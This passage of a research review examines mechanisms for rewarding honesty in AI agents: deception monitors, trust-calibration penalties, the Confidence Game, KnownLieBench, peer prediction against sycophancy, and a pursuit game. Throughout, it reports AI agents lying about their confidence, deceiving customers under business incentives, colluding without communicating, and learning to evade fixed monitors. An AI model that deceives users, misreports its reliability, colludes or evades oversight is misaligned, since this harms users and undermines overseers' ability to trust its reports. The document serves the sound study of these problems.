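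The advice on the penalty's weight is also too optimistic. Li, Liu and colleagues say that for task rewards between 0 and 1, any λ above 1 offsets the gain from deception. This assumes that every deception leads to a confirmed accusation that scores the full 1. If deceiving raises the task reward from 0 to 1 and the verifier confirms 91% of deceptions, λ must be above 1.10. The verifier gives only 0.5 when the problem is real but the accusation is vague or overstated. If all confirmed accusations score 0.5, at the same 91% rate, λ must be above 2.2.

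A weaker monitor worked about as well. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct monitored the Qwen3-8B agent, deception in the role-play was 5.6% and WebShop success was 85.2%. Li, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that small models could oversee more capable ones. The verifier was still Qwen3-8B, though, so a model of the same kind as the agent checked every accusation. A test with a weaker verifier would give better evidence of whether people could oversee systems more capable than themselves.

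### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

Training against an imperfect detector can teach an agent to evade it. Li, Liu and colleagues found that fixed monitors became less effective as training went on.

OpenAI's stated practice is to keep a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, out of the reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. Automated graders should not see the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The aim is to keep the reasoning useful to monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

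The practice lapsed in some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, where graders saw the chain of thought, as Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes. The role-play test would not meet the guideline either, because its reward model reads the agent's reasoning as well as its reply.

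## Penalising trust that does not match observed reliability

A designer can penalise misplaced trust without reading an agent's reasoning or proving that a particular claim was a lie. The penalty needs only a measure of how far a listener trusts a speaker and a record of how often the speaker has been right. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, describe the goal as appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance, and point to earlier models in which an agent acts to reduce trust it has not earned. A simple formula for that goal, adapted from the illustrative trust term in the locked-door example, is

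penalty = (trust − estimated reliability)²

Suppose 8 of a speaker's 10 claims have proved right. The raw share is 0.8, but raw shares are erratic when there are few claims. A single correct claim, for example, would give a share of 1. A uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives a steadier estimate of (right claims + 1) ÷ (all claims + 2), which here is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. If the listener's trust is 0.95, the penalty is the squared difference, (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.04.

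### Charging the listener or the speaker

If the penalty applies to the listener, it learns to set its trust at 0.75. Trust of 0.55 would also incur a penalty of 0.04, so the listener has as much reason to stop ignoring a reliable source as to stop believing an unreliable one. The penalty gives the speaker no direct reason to change its claims.

Penalising the speaker teaches it not to invite more trust than its record supports, as in the locked-door example. The speaker's penalty should apply only when the listener's trust exceeds the speaker's reliability. Otherwise, a speaker with a reliability of 0.75 and a listener's trust of 0.55 would lose 0.04, and could recover it through any tactic, honest or not, that raised the listener's trust.

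Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022), in *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, trained agents to choose whom to trust, but did not penalise them for trust that didn't match observed reliability. The agents sit on a grid and have to agree on the value 1, although some start with 0. At each step, every agent sends its value to its neighbours, then picks a value at random from its own and those of the neighbours it trusts. Unreliable agents always send 0. An agent either trusts a neighbour or doesn't, and can change this for one neighbour per step. It earns 1 when it and its neighbours all hold the correct value, and −1 otherwise.

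An agent that trusts four neighbours, one of them unreliable, picks up the wrong value from that neighbour one time in five. Ignoring the unreliable neighbour removes the risk, and groups that learned whom to trust reached agreement more often than groups in which everyone trusted everyone. But the reward doesn't require trust to match reliability, so an agent that already holds the value 1 can keep it by ignoring all its neighbours, including the reliable ones. A penalty on the gap between trust and reliability would reduce the agent's reward for doing this. The agent's choice also depends only on its current trust settings, not on the messages it has received, so it can learn to ignore a particular neighbour but not how to judge a new one.

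### The Confidence Game

The unreliable agents in that experiment follow a fixed rule, so there is no speaker to train. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses a speaker that considers its reputation when choosing its claims. In each of two rounds, a user has a task that she can do herself or delegate to an AI agent.

In their experiments, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. She always succeeds if she does it herself, but the effort reduces her payoff by 0.50. Delegating carries a fee of 0.10, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.85 on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one. The user earns 0.50 if she does the task herself. If she delegates, she earns on average the agent's chance of success minus 0.10, so she should delegate only if that chance is above 0.60. If she could tell easy tasks from hard ones, she would delegate every easy task and do the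 hard ones herself.

Only the agent knows which kind of task it has. It reports high or low confidence, and the user then decides whether to delegate. If she does, the agent collects the fee even if it fails. If she doesn't, she never learns whether the agent could have done the task.

Mirsky and colleagues distinguish trust in a partner's competence from trust in its willingness to cooperate, and the user has to judge both. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever maximises the weighted sum of its fees across rounds. The user starts with probabilities that the agent is able and that it is honest, and updates both by Bayes' rule.

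### When the user accepts a high report

In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect. If high confidence wins the fee, it reports high confidence on every task. The user allows for this, and delegates only if enough high reports come from easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues capture this in a trust index. While the user's beliefs about ability and honesty are independent, it equals

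trust index = odds that a task is easy ÷ probability that the agent is strategic

Suppose the user thinks the agent is 50% likely to be able and 50% likely to be honest. Half the tasks are then easy, so the odds of an easy task are 1 and the index is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. With these payoffs she needs an index of at least 1.8, so she accepts a high report. If she thought the agent was only 30% likely to be honest, the index would be 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 and she would do the task herself.

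| Region | When it arises | What the user does in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Index below 1.8 | Never delegates |
| Boundary | Index exactly 1.8 | Is indifferent after a high report |
| Conditional trust | Index of 1.8 or more | Delegates after a high report |
| Blind trust, a part of conditional trust | Strong belief in the agent's ability, with some doubt about its honesty | May delegate whatever the report |

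In the distrust region, the agent earns nothing whatever it reports, so it has no reason to be honest and none to lie.

### Why honest reporting unravels

If the user expects every agent to report honestly in the first round, she takes a high report as proof that the task is easy. Easy tasks fail 15% of the time, so she treats a failure as an honest mistake and doesn't change her opinion of the agent. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence, collect the fee, and keep its reputation, even though it will probably fail.

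Telling the truth would hurt the agent's reputation, because able agents have easy tasks more often. If the user starts at 50% on both questions, she assigns an 80% probability to the agent being able after a high report and 20% after a low one. The trust index for the second round is 4.25 after a high report and 0.94 after a low one. An agent with a hard task earns the fee in both rounds if it lies and in neither if it admits the task is hard. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, because the user's expectation of honesty makes lying safe.

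Once the user expects some lies, a failure counts as evidence against the agent. How often a strategic agent then lies about hard tasks depends on the reputation it starts with:

- If the user would still trust it after a failure, it always lies.
- If a success would preserve her trust but a failure would destroy it, lying earns the current fee and risks the next one with probability 0.85. The agent always lies if the first fee carries more than 46% of the total weight, and otherwise lies some of the time.
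- If delegation after a high report would end her trust whatever the outcome, the agent always lies when the first fee carries more than half the weight, and otherwise some of the time.

Starting at 50% on both questions puts the agent in the middle case. If the first fee has less than 46% of the weight, the equilibrium formulas imply that the agent lies on about 65% of hard tasks. Within that range, caring more about the future doesn't make the agent lie less, and changes only how readily the user delegates in the second round. The agent also can't stop lying altogether, because the user would then go back to reading failures as honest mistakes.

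A strategic agent can also give a low report to hide that a task is easy. Arghal and colleagues show that this can benefit the agent only if the user thinks that honest agents are a minority.

### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues put the language model gpt-oss-120b in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so a false report could not come from misjudging its own ability. They also told it in the prompt that it was a strategic agent and should maximise its payoff. The experiment therefore measures how the model plays a game that rewards lying, not whether it would lie unprompted.

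Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and weights on the two rounds, the model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. Where the equilibrium is to lie on every hard task, it lied on 72% of them. One reason seems to be that it underestimated the user's trust. On average, it put the chance that she would delegate after a report of high confidence at 68%, although she was certain to delegate.

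The model also answered multiple-choice maths questions, first outside the game and then inside it. Outside the game, its average confidence was 0.82 and its accuracy 0.73. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.10 to 0.19. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.29 to 0.14, so the model's stated confidence became less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

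The user's losses help in choosing whether to penalise the listener or the speaker. In the game with known probabilities, a user who took the model's reports at face value lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the model lied, and responded as well as possible, would have avoided only 29% of that loss. The other 71% came from information that the reports no longer contained. Penalising the listener for misplaced trust can therefore recover at most 29% of the loss, and recovering the rest requires a change in the speaker. When the user was 90% sure that the agent was honest, 95% of the loss was unavoidable for her.

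These figures come from one model, and the amount of lying varied with the wording of the prompt.

### What a penalty on outcomes can do

The unravelling argument covers only reputation. The user can refuse to delegate again, but she can't directly penalise the agent for a failure. A designer who writes the agent's reward can include such a penalty. Arghal and colleagues mention an earlier model of this sort, Guo and Shmaya's *Costly Miscalibration* (2021), in which the speaker's objective includes a penalty for miscalibration.

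Suppose that in the last round the agent receives a penalty F if the user delegates after a high report and the agent then fails. On a hard task, a high report yields an average reward of 0.10 − 0.85F. On an easy task, it yields 0.10 − 0.15F. Any penalty between 0.12 and 0.66 makes the first figure negative and the second positive, so the agent reports both kinds of task truthfully. The penalty works even though no single failure proves that the agent lied, because failures are much more common after false high reports than after honest ones.

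If tasks came in many degrees of difficulty, the size of the fine would matter more. With a fine of 0.12, the agent would still claim high confidence on a task it had a 50% chance of completing, although the user would do better to keep that task. With a fine of 0.25, claiming high confidence is worthwhile for the agent only when its chance of success is above 0.60, which is the user's own threshold for handing over a task. The designer has to know what the user stands to gain or lose in order to set the fine.

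A penalty on the gap between trust and reliability is a weaker deterrent, because each lie changes only one entry in a record. If the earlier agent, with 8 successes in 10 delegated tasks and trust of 0.95, admits that its next task is hard, the user keeps the task and the penalty stays at 0.04. If it lies and fails, its estimated reliability falls to 9 ÷ 13 = 0.69 and the penalty rises to 0.066. With the 15% chance of success included, lying raises the penalty by 0.021 on average. The penalty therefore needs a weight of at least 4.7 to outweigh the fee of 0.10.

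With 80 successes in 100 tasks, the same lie raises the penalty by only 0.002, so the weight has to be about 50 to deter it. A fixed weight therefore deters a newcomer but lets an established agent lie, much as an agent with a strong reputation lies freely in the Confidence Game. Counting only the last ten or twenty claims would stop the effect of a lie from shrinking as the record grows, but would make the estimate of reliability noisier.

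The record also leaves out every task the user did not delegate to the agent. An agent can keep a likely failure off its record by reporting low confidence so that the user does the task instead, and the user then can't tell whether the agent would have succeeded. In training, the designer can fill this gap by running the agent on those tasks anyway and scoring its confidence reports on all of them.

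### Customers with different levels of trust

The user in the Confidence Game learns from failures, but a customer who receives a false explanation may never find out that it was false. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes KnownLieBench, a benchmark in which language models act as customer-service agents for companies that would rather not give customers what they are owed. In one case, a customer is entitled to a refund to their card, but the company wants to pay in store credit.

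The benchmark has 112 cases in eight areas, such as airline refunds and vehicle recalls. In 64 of them the customer is owed something, and in the other 48 a refusal is correct. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and the results include only conversations where it answered correctly. MASK uses similar neutral questions, but here the answers are checked against a written policy. In one condition the model has a private business incentive to deny the claim, and in another it is told to lie.

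Another language model plays the customer. Its trust in the agent, t, starts at 0.85, 0.50 or 0.20 and carries over between the 14 cases in an area. After each case, one event changes t, which stays between 0 and 1.

| Event | Change in trust | At 0.20 | At 0.50 | At 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer detects a lie | −(0.10 + 0.45t) | −0.190 | −0.325 | −0.483 |
| Customer challenges the agent but detects no lie | −(0.04 + 0.10t) | −0.060 | −0.090 | −0.125 |
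| Agent lies undetected | +0.01 | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Agent discloses what the customer is owed | +0.24t(1 − t) | +0.038 | +0.060 | +0.031 |
| Nothing of note happens | +0.10t(1 − t) | +0.016 | +0.025 | +0.013 |

A detected lie lowers trust in an agent from 0.85 to 0.37, and the agent then needs ten disclosures in a row to get back above 0.85. An undetected lie raises trust slightly. When trust is above about 0.89, an undetected lie raises it more than an uneventful case does.

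Across 18 models, the customer's starting level of trust hardly changed how often agents lied. In cases where the customer was owed something, agents lied 24% to 25% of the time when they had only an incentive to lie, and about 69% of the time when they were instructed to. The agent's prompt doesn't reveal how much the customer trusts it, so trust could affect the agent's behaviour only through the customer's replies. Lying rates varied far more between models than between trust levels. With only the incentive, GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half the cases.

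Trust did change what happened after a lie. The next table covers the 11 models that lied most under the incentive. In most areas, a lie succeeds if the customer doesn't detect it and doesn't get what they are owed.

| Condition | Lies detected, low trust | Lies detected, high trust | Lies that succeeded, low trust | Lies that succeeded, high trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive only | 72% | 32% | 18% | 58% |
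| Instructions to lie | 95% | 57% | 5% | 43% |

Much of this difference is built into the simulation, because the prompts describe trusting customers as taking the agent's word and distrustful ones as tending to check the policy. The results show how excess trust harms a customer who behaves this way, but they aren't evidence of how people's trust changes.

The main experiments evaluate existing models. A smaller set trains two open models but doesn't use the customer's trust as a training signal. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on its own conversations in which the customer got what they were owed reduced its lying under the incentive from 51% to 40% of cases. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning on the same kind of outcome made no clear difference.

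### Trust as a measure of honesty

Using the customer's trust itself as the reward can favour a model that lies, even though trust falls sharply when a lie is discovered. In KnownLieBench, starting from a trust of 0.50 and with only the incentive, GPT-5.4-mini told no lies in the scored cases, yet lost 0.065 of trust on average. Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 12.5% of the scored cases, but the customer detected none of those lies, and the customer's trust in it rose by 0.136.

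Such a reward also stops deterring lies once trust reaches zero. Most of the models instructed to lie ended at zero when they started at a trust of 0.20 or 0.50. After that, another lie could bring no further penalty, as with an agent in the distrust region of the Confidence Game.

Comparing trust with reliability avoids favouring the liar only if reliability is measured from the written policy and the customer's records, not from what the customer noticed. Even then, the penalty would miss Gemini-2.5-Flash's lies, because the model told no lie in 87.5% of the scored cases and the customer's trust stayed below that rate, ending at about 0.64. A speaker penalised only for excess trust can keep lying as long as its listeners trust it less than its record would justify.

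## Paying for predictions of others' answers when the truth is unknown

A record of reliability requires someone to check which claims were right, which may be impossible when a question concerns private opinions or is too hard for anyone to verify. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in *Science* in 2004, rewards honest answers to such questions. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. The payment depends only on these reports, so the designer doesn't need to know the right answer or what respondents actually believe.

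### The two scores

The information score rewards an answer for being more common than the respondents predicted:

information score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of all respondents' predictions. Suppose 30% of respondents answer yes and 70% answer no, but everyone predicted 20% and 80%. Those who said yes earn ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Those who said no earn ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or about −0.13, even though they are the majority.

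The prediction score penalises a respondent for misjudging the split. For each answer, it multiplies the actual share by the logarithm of the respondent's predicted share divided by the actual share, and then adds the results. A respondent who predicted 20/80 gets

0.30 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.30) + 0.70 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.70) ≈ −0.03

A perfect prediction gets the maximum score of 0. The scoring rule is proper, so a respondent who is unsure how others' answers will split does best by stating the shares it expects.

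With equal weight on the two scores, each yes respondent in this example earns 0.38 in total and each no respondent earns −0.16. The payments sum to zero across the whole group.

### Why an honest answer should be surprisingly common

Suppose everyone knows that either 20% or 60% of people would honestly answer yes to a question, and considers the two figures equally likely. A respondent's own honest answer is evidence about which figure is right. By Bayes' rule, someone whose honest answer is yes gives the 60% figure a probability of 0.75, and so expects 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of people to say yes. Someone whose honest answer is no gives the 60% figure a probability of one third, and so expects 33% to say yes.

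A yes respondent expects 50% of the group to say yes. It knows that other yes respondents will predict 50% and no respondents 33%, so the group's prediction must be below 50%, and it expects yes to be more common than predicted. A no respondent expects 67% to say no, while yes respondents predict only 50%, so it also expects its own answer to be more common than predicted. The table gives the information scores in a large, honest group.

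| People who would honestly say yes | Score for saying yes | Score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

On average, a respondent whose honest answer is yes scores 0.11 by saying yes and −0.19 by saying no, while one whose honest answer is no scores 0.05 by saying no and −0.28 by saying yes.

In general, choosing an answer amounts to choosing a forecast. An answer's information score is the average amount by which other respondents' log probability for the actual split would rise if they learned that one more person had given that answer. If 60% actually answer yes, one more yes would raise a yes respondent's probability for that split from 0.75 to 0.90, and a no respondent's from 0.33 to 0.60. The average of ln(0.90 ÷ 0.75) and ln(0.60 ÷ 0.33), weighted 60/40, is the 0.34 in the table. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so the best forecast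 uses the respondent's real answer as evidence.

Prelec showed that no answer has a higher expected score than an honest one. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) prove in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that in a large group, repeating someone else's opinion has a strictly lower expected score than answering honestly.

The proof assumes a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same probabilities for the possible splits, and these then differ between respondents only because of their own answers. If respondents who answer no had a separate reason to expect many yes answers, the predicted share could exceed 50%, and a respondent who answers yes would no longer expect that answer to be surprisingly common. The designer doesn't need to know the prior. Respondents must also form their answers independently once the split is fixed, and there must be enough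 of them that one answer barely changes the shares. The proof shows only that one respondent can't gain by lying while the others are honest, so it doesn't cover collusion.

### Collusion, small groups and later mechanisms

If everyone agrees to say yes and to predict that 100% will say yes, everyone earns ln(1) = 0. Honest information scores in the example average 0.07, but with equal weights the group's total payment is zero whether its members collude or answer honestly. On a yes-or-no question, a group whose members all report the opposite of their real answer earns exactly what an honest group would.

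The Bayesian truth serum is one of a family of methods called peer prediction, which score reports against other respondents' reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's 2005 version pays respondents according to how well their reports predict a randomly chosen peer's report, but the designer has to know the common prior. Like the truth serum, it has uninformative equilibria that can pay at least as much as truthful reporting, according to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026). *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that this problem is unavoidable when respondents can coordinate on signals that take little effort to observe. For instance, students grading one another's essays could all grade by the title and agree without reading further.

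Later mechanisms score respondents over several questions and pay for mutual information, a measure of how much one respondent's reports reveal about another's. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) uses the example of hospitals that label medical data. Two hospitals that label every case benign always agree, but they earn nothing because their labels reveal nothing about each other's. However, two hospitals that both swapped "benign" and "malignant" would earn as much as honest ones, and students who grade by title would still earn something.

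Small groups need a different rule, because each person's answer noticeably changes the share giving each answer. Witkowski and Parkes's Robust Bayesian Truth Serum (2012) works for yes-or-no questions with as few as three people. To score Ann's answer, it takes Ben's prediction of the share of yes answers, raises it if Ann says yes and lowers it if she says no, and scores the result by squared error against Carl's answer. If Ann's honest answer is yes, she has evidence Ben didn't use in his prediction, so raising it brings it closer to the probability she gives to Carl saying yes.

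The Peer Truth Serum (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) pays a respondent for matching a peer's answer, and pays more if that answer has been rare, without asking for predictions. If 80% of past answers were yes, a match on yes might pay 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 and a match on no 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Someone who knows only the past shares expects to earn 1 from either answer, so they have no reason to prefer one without further evidence.

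### Language models that help predict one another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers. Several language models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read earns

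ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

A participant earns 0.92 if reading their answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, and loses 0.69 if it lowers the probability to 0.1. The participants make no predictions themselves, and the expert can be much weaker than they are. With a shared prior, honest answers and honest estimates form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove that this holds approximately for large, varied groups whose priors differ.

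To test the score in training, they first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then scored answers from four copies of Llama, one of which they had told to deceive, and paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. Training the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in 120,000 such pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy without using an answer key. The expert had 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better as a training signal than direct judgements from a model with 7 billion. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subject areas.

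The pairs were fixed before this training began, so the model could not try new answers and learn which ones exploited the expert. Reinforcement learning on newly generated answers would be a harder test.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how strongly the scores of individual answers correlated with correctness, using participant models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge, in parameters | Peer prediction | Direct judgement |
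|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did best with a small expert. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a weak expert relies more on the answers it reads, because a capable one can largely work out the answer alone. This doesn't explain why the correlation turned negative with larger experts, with wrong answers scoring slightly higher. The 7-billion-parameter judge had the highest correlation, so a designer with a capable and trustworthy judge should probably ask it directly.

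Results also varied by subject. Average scores and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The theorems don't cover collusion. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when one of four was deceptive, but deceptive participants scored higher when they made up half the group or more. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants generally still scored higher, though results varied by subject when three of the four were deceptive.

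*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* uses peer prediction without training the models' weights. Several different models evaluate another model's answers and earn a score based on mutual information.

### The truth serum as a training reward

Mytsyk and colleagues used Prelec's two scores to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to adapt their answers to what the user seems to believe. They treat 64 responses by one model to the same question as the respondents. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of the others' answers, and training reinforces the responses that score above the group's average.

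They had ChatGPT draft 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement giving the user's opinion, then checked them and kept 100 for the final test. SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, initially changed its answer on 23% of the test questions when the user's statement was added, and was right on 80% with the statement present. The table shows the percentage-point changes in these figures under different rewards.

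| Reward | Answers changed by the statement | Accuracy with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Both of Prelec's scores | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 | −13 |
| Correctness, from an answer key | −18 | +17 |

The full reward reduced sycophancy about as much as the answer key did. The information score alone failed because nothing kept the predictions accurate. If 60% of responses follow the user but the predicted share is only 45%, the sycophantic answer earns ln(0.60 ÷ 0.45) = 0.29. The prediction score corrects this over time by rewarding responses that accurately predict how many others will follow the user.

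It is harder to explain why the prediction score worked on its own, because that score doesn't depend on the answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have had an effect, since it told the model that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward. They conjecture that giving larger rewards for rarer answers is what reduces sycophancy, which would fit with the Peer Truth Serum succeeding and the robust version failing. But the robust version's rewards are also much noisier, because it compares each response with only two others.

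The effect did not carry over reliably to other models. On the same test, three of the four other models became 1 to 3 points more likely to change their answers, a difference that could be due to chance. The fourth, Phi-3, improved by 9 points, but only after Mytsyk and colleagues used the answer key to choose which stage of training to keep. All five models held their positions longer when the user kept pushing back, though the gain was statistically significant for only three.

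Each result comes from a single training run. If an answer key is available, fine-tuning on labelled examples is the better choice. It reduced changed answers to 1%, compared with 4% for the truth serum, and raised accuracy by 22 points with about one eightieth of the compute.

### When models share the same errors

Peer prediction rewards respondents for reporting what they believe, so a group that believes something false is rewarded for saying it. Suppose 90% of a group of models give the same wrong answer and the predicted share is 85%. The wrong answer scores ln(0.90 ÷ 0.85) = 0.06, and the right one scores ln(0.10 ÷ 0.15) = −0.41. Training on these scores would reinforce the error. If all the models gave the wrong answer and predicted that they would, every response would score 0 and training would change nothing.

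Qiu and colleagues' training has a similar weakness. Their theorem compares a participant's honest answer with other answers the same participant could have given, but the training pairs compare answers from different participants. A participant that shares the group's error can help the expert predict the others' answers better than a participant that knows the truth can.

The surprisingly popular algorithm (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) is meant to find the truth even when most respondents are wrong, by choosing the answer that is more common than predicted. Suppose 80% of respondents think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict that 95% will agree. The other 20% know it isn't, but expect 80% to get it wrong. On average, respondents predict that 8% will say it isn't the capital, but 20% do, so the algorithm correctly chooses that answer. This works only if a minority knows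 the truth and anticipates the majority's mistake.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models rarely form such a minority. They asked five models each question 25 times and tried several ways of combining the 125 answers, including majority voting and the surprisingly popular algorithm. None consistently beat a single answer. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. On the other question sets, it did no better than chance.

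The models were better at predicting how other models would answer than at identifying the truth. Rewarding a model for predicting others' answers can therefore improve its knowledge of other models without making its own answers more accurate. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models to choose A, B, C or D in response to random strings of characters, some pairs of models agreed more often than expected by chance. Models can thus coordinate on something other than the truth without communicating, as the students who grade by title do.

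Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. The standard formula for equally correlated errors gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5, so the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. By the same formula, any number of such judges would provide no more information than about five independent ones (1 ÷ 0.21). The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different companies.

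Agreement is more useful when models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement between different models to choose among 12 candidate solutions to reasoning problems. This method chose better than the others tested, but errors the models shared still limited its accuracy.

A designer who can check a few answers can instead compare some reports with evaluations by trusted people, such as teaching assistants who regrade a limited number of essays. Gao and colleagues show that this simpler method gives stronger incentives for honesty than many peer-prediction mechanisms and needs fewer trusted evaluations. A designer training language models could likewise check a random sample of answers by hand, provided the models can't predict which ones will be checked.

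## A pursuit game that pays agents for predicting each other's beliefs

The Bayesian truth serum rewards respondents for predicting how others will answer, while Oguntola and colleagues reward agents for predicting what others believe. Because these agents answer no questions, the training procedure reads each agent's beliefs from the labelled units in its network and compares them with what the other agents predicted. The researchers tested this reward in a small pursuit game, where one side gains by concealing a location and the other by finding it.

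### Two landmarks and a pursuer

Two green agents and a red adversary move around a flat world with two landmarks. One landmark is the target, but at first no agent knows which. At each step, the green agents share a reward equal to the adversary's distance from the target minus the nearest green agent's distance from it. The adversary's reward is the negative of its own distance from the target. If the nearest green agent is 0.2 from the target and the adversary is 1.0 away, the green team's reward is 0.8 and the adversary's is -1.0.

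The episode ends when time runs out or when the adversary reaches either landmark. The adversary earns a bonus for reaching the target and pays a penalty of the same size for reaching the other landmark. The amount starts at 1 and shrinks to 0 by the time limit, so an adversary that arrives a quarter of the way through gains or loses 0.75. (The printed formula has these two signs reversed, but the description beside it is clear.)

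Each green agent sees a weighted sum of the green agents' distances from the target, so if the sum falls as an agent approaches the left landmark, that landmark is probably the target. The weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, which makes it harder for an agent to tell how much of a change came from its own movement. The adversary doesn't see this sum and has to infer the target from the green agents' movements. The green team needs one agent near the target to score well, but if both go there, they show the adversary where it is.

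### From a belief to a prediction of a belief

Every agent has beliefs about which landmark is the target and what the weights are. An agent's network predicts another agent's belief by adding a learned correction to its own. Suppose a green agent is 90% sure that the target is on the left. With a correction of −0.4 for the adversary, it predicts that the adversary gives the left landmark a probability of 50%. Without a correction, the green agent would assume that the adversary knows everything it knows, so it could never predict a false belief that it doesn't share.

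The reward is the task reward minus λ times the average prediction error, where λ is a weight the designer sets. To use this reward, the designer must list in advance the facts that every agent has beliefs about, and the game must supply the true value of each. The training procedure must also have access to every agent's beliefs, including those of opponents.

The reward can't change the belief units, so the agents can't misreport their beliefs to make themselves predictable. They can still become predictable through their movements, which affect what they and others learn. A green agent that stays still learns little about the target, so its belief stays near 50% and is easy for its partner to predict.

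### What the trained agents did

Training alternated between the two sides every 100,000 steps, with one side learning while the other's policy stayed fixed. The table shows average rewards over five training runs, each tested on 20 episodes. All agents with the prediction reward also had belief units.

| Which agents had the prediction reward | Green team's reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
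| None, and no belief units either | 1.889 ± 0.23 | −15.32 ± 0.51 |
| None, but all had belief units | 2.209 ± 0.11 | −15.17 ± 0.29 |
| Green agents only | 2.760 ± 0.44 | −17.78 ± 0.32 |
| Adversary only | 1.636 ± 0.41 | −14.01 ± 0.30 |

Each side did better when it had the prediction reward, and its opponent did worse. Compared with using belief units alone, the green team gained 0.55 when it had the reward, and the adversary gained 1.16 when it had the reward instead. No run gave the reward to both sides.

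The green team's gain is less certain than the adversary's. Oguntola and colleagues describe the figures after the ± signs as variances. If these are variances between the five runs, the green team's gain is about 1.7 standard errors and the adversary's is 3.4. The averages also come from the best training settings found, which may favour the versions with the prediction reward because they have an extra setting, λ, to tune. Oguntola and colleagues call the results preliminary.

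In the runs without the prediction reward, the green agents drifted towards different landmarks and the adversary seemed to drift at random. Green agents with the reward also split up, but in some episodes they swapped landmarks. A swap could mislead an adversary that judged the target from their early movements. The adversary with the reward was more decisive and moved quickly to a landmark.

Moving quickly can improve the adversary's score even if it doesn't know which landmark is the target. Suppose the landmarks are 0.6 apart and the adversary hovers halfway between them for 50 steps. It loses 0.3 per step, or 15 in total. If it instead picks a landmark at random and gets there in 10 steps, it loses 1.5 in distance when it guesses right and 4.5 when it guesses wrong. The bonus and the penalty cancel out on average, so it loses about 3 on average by guessing. Oguntola and colleagues don't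 report how often the adversary reached the target, so its higher score could come from faster guesses as well as from better ones.

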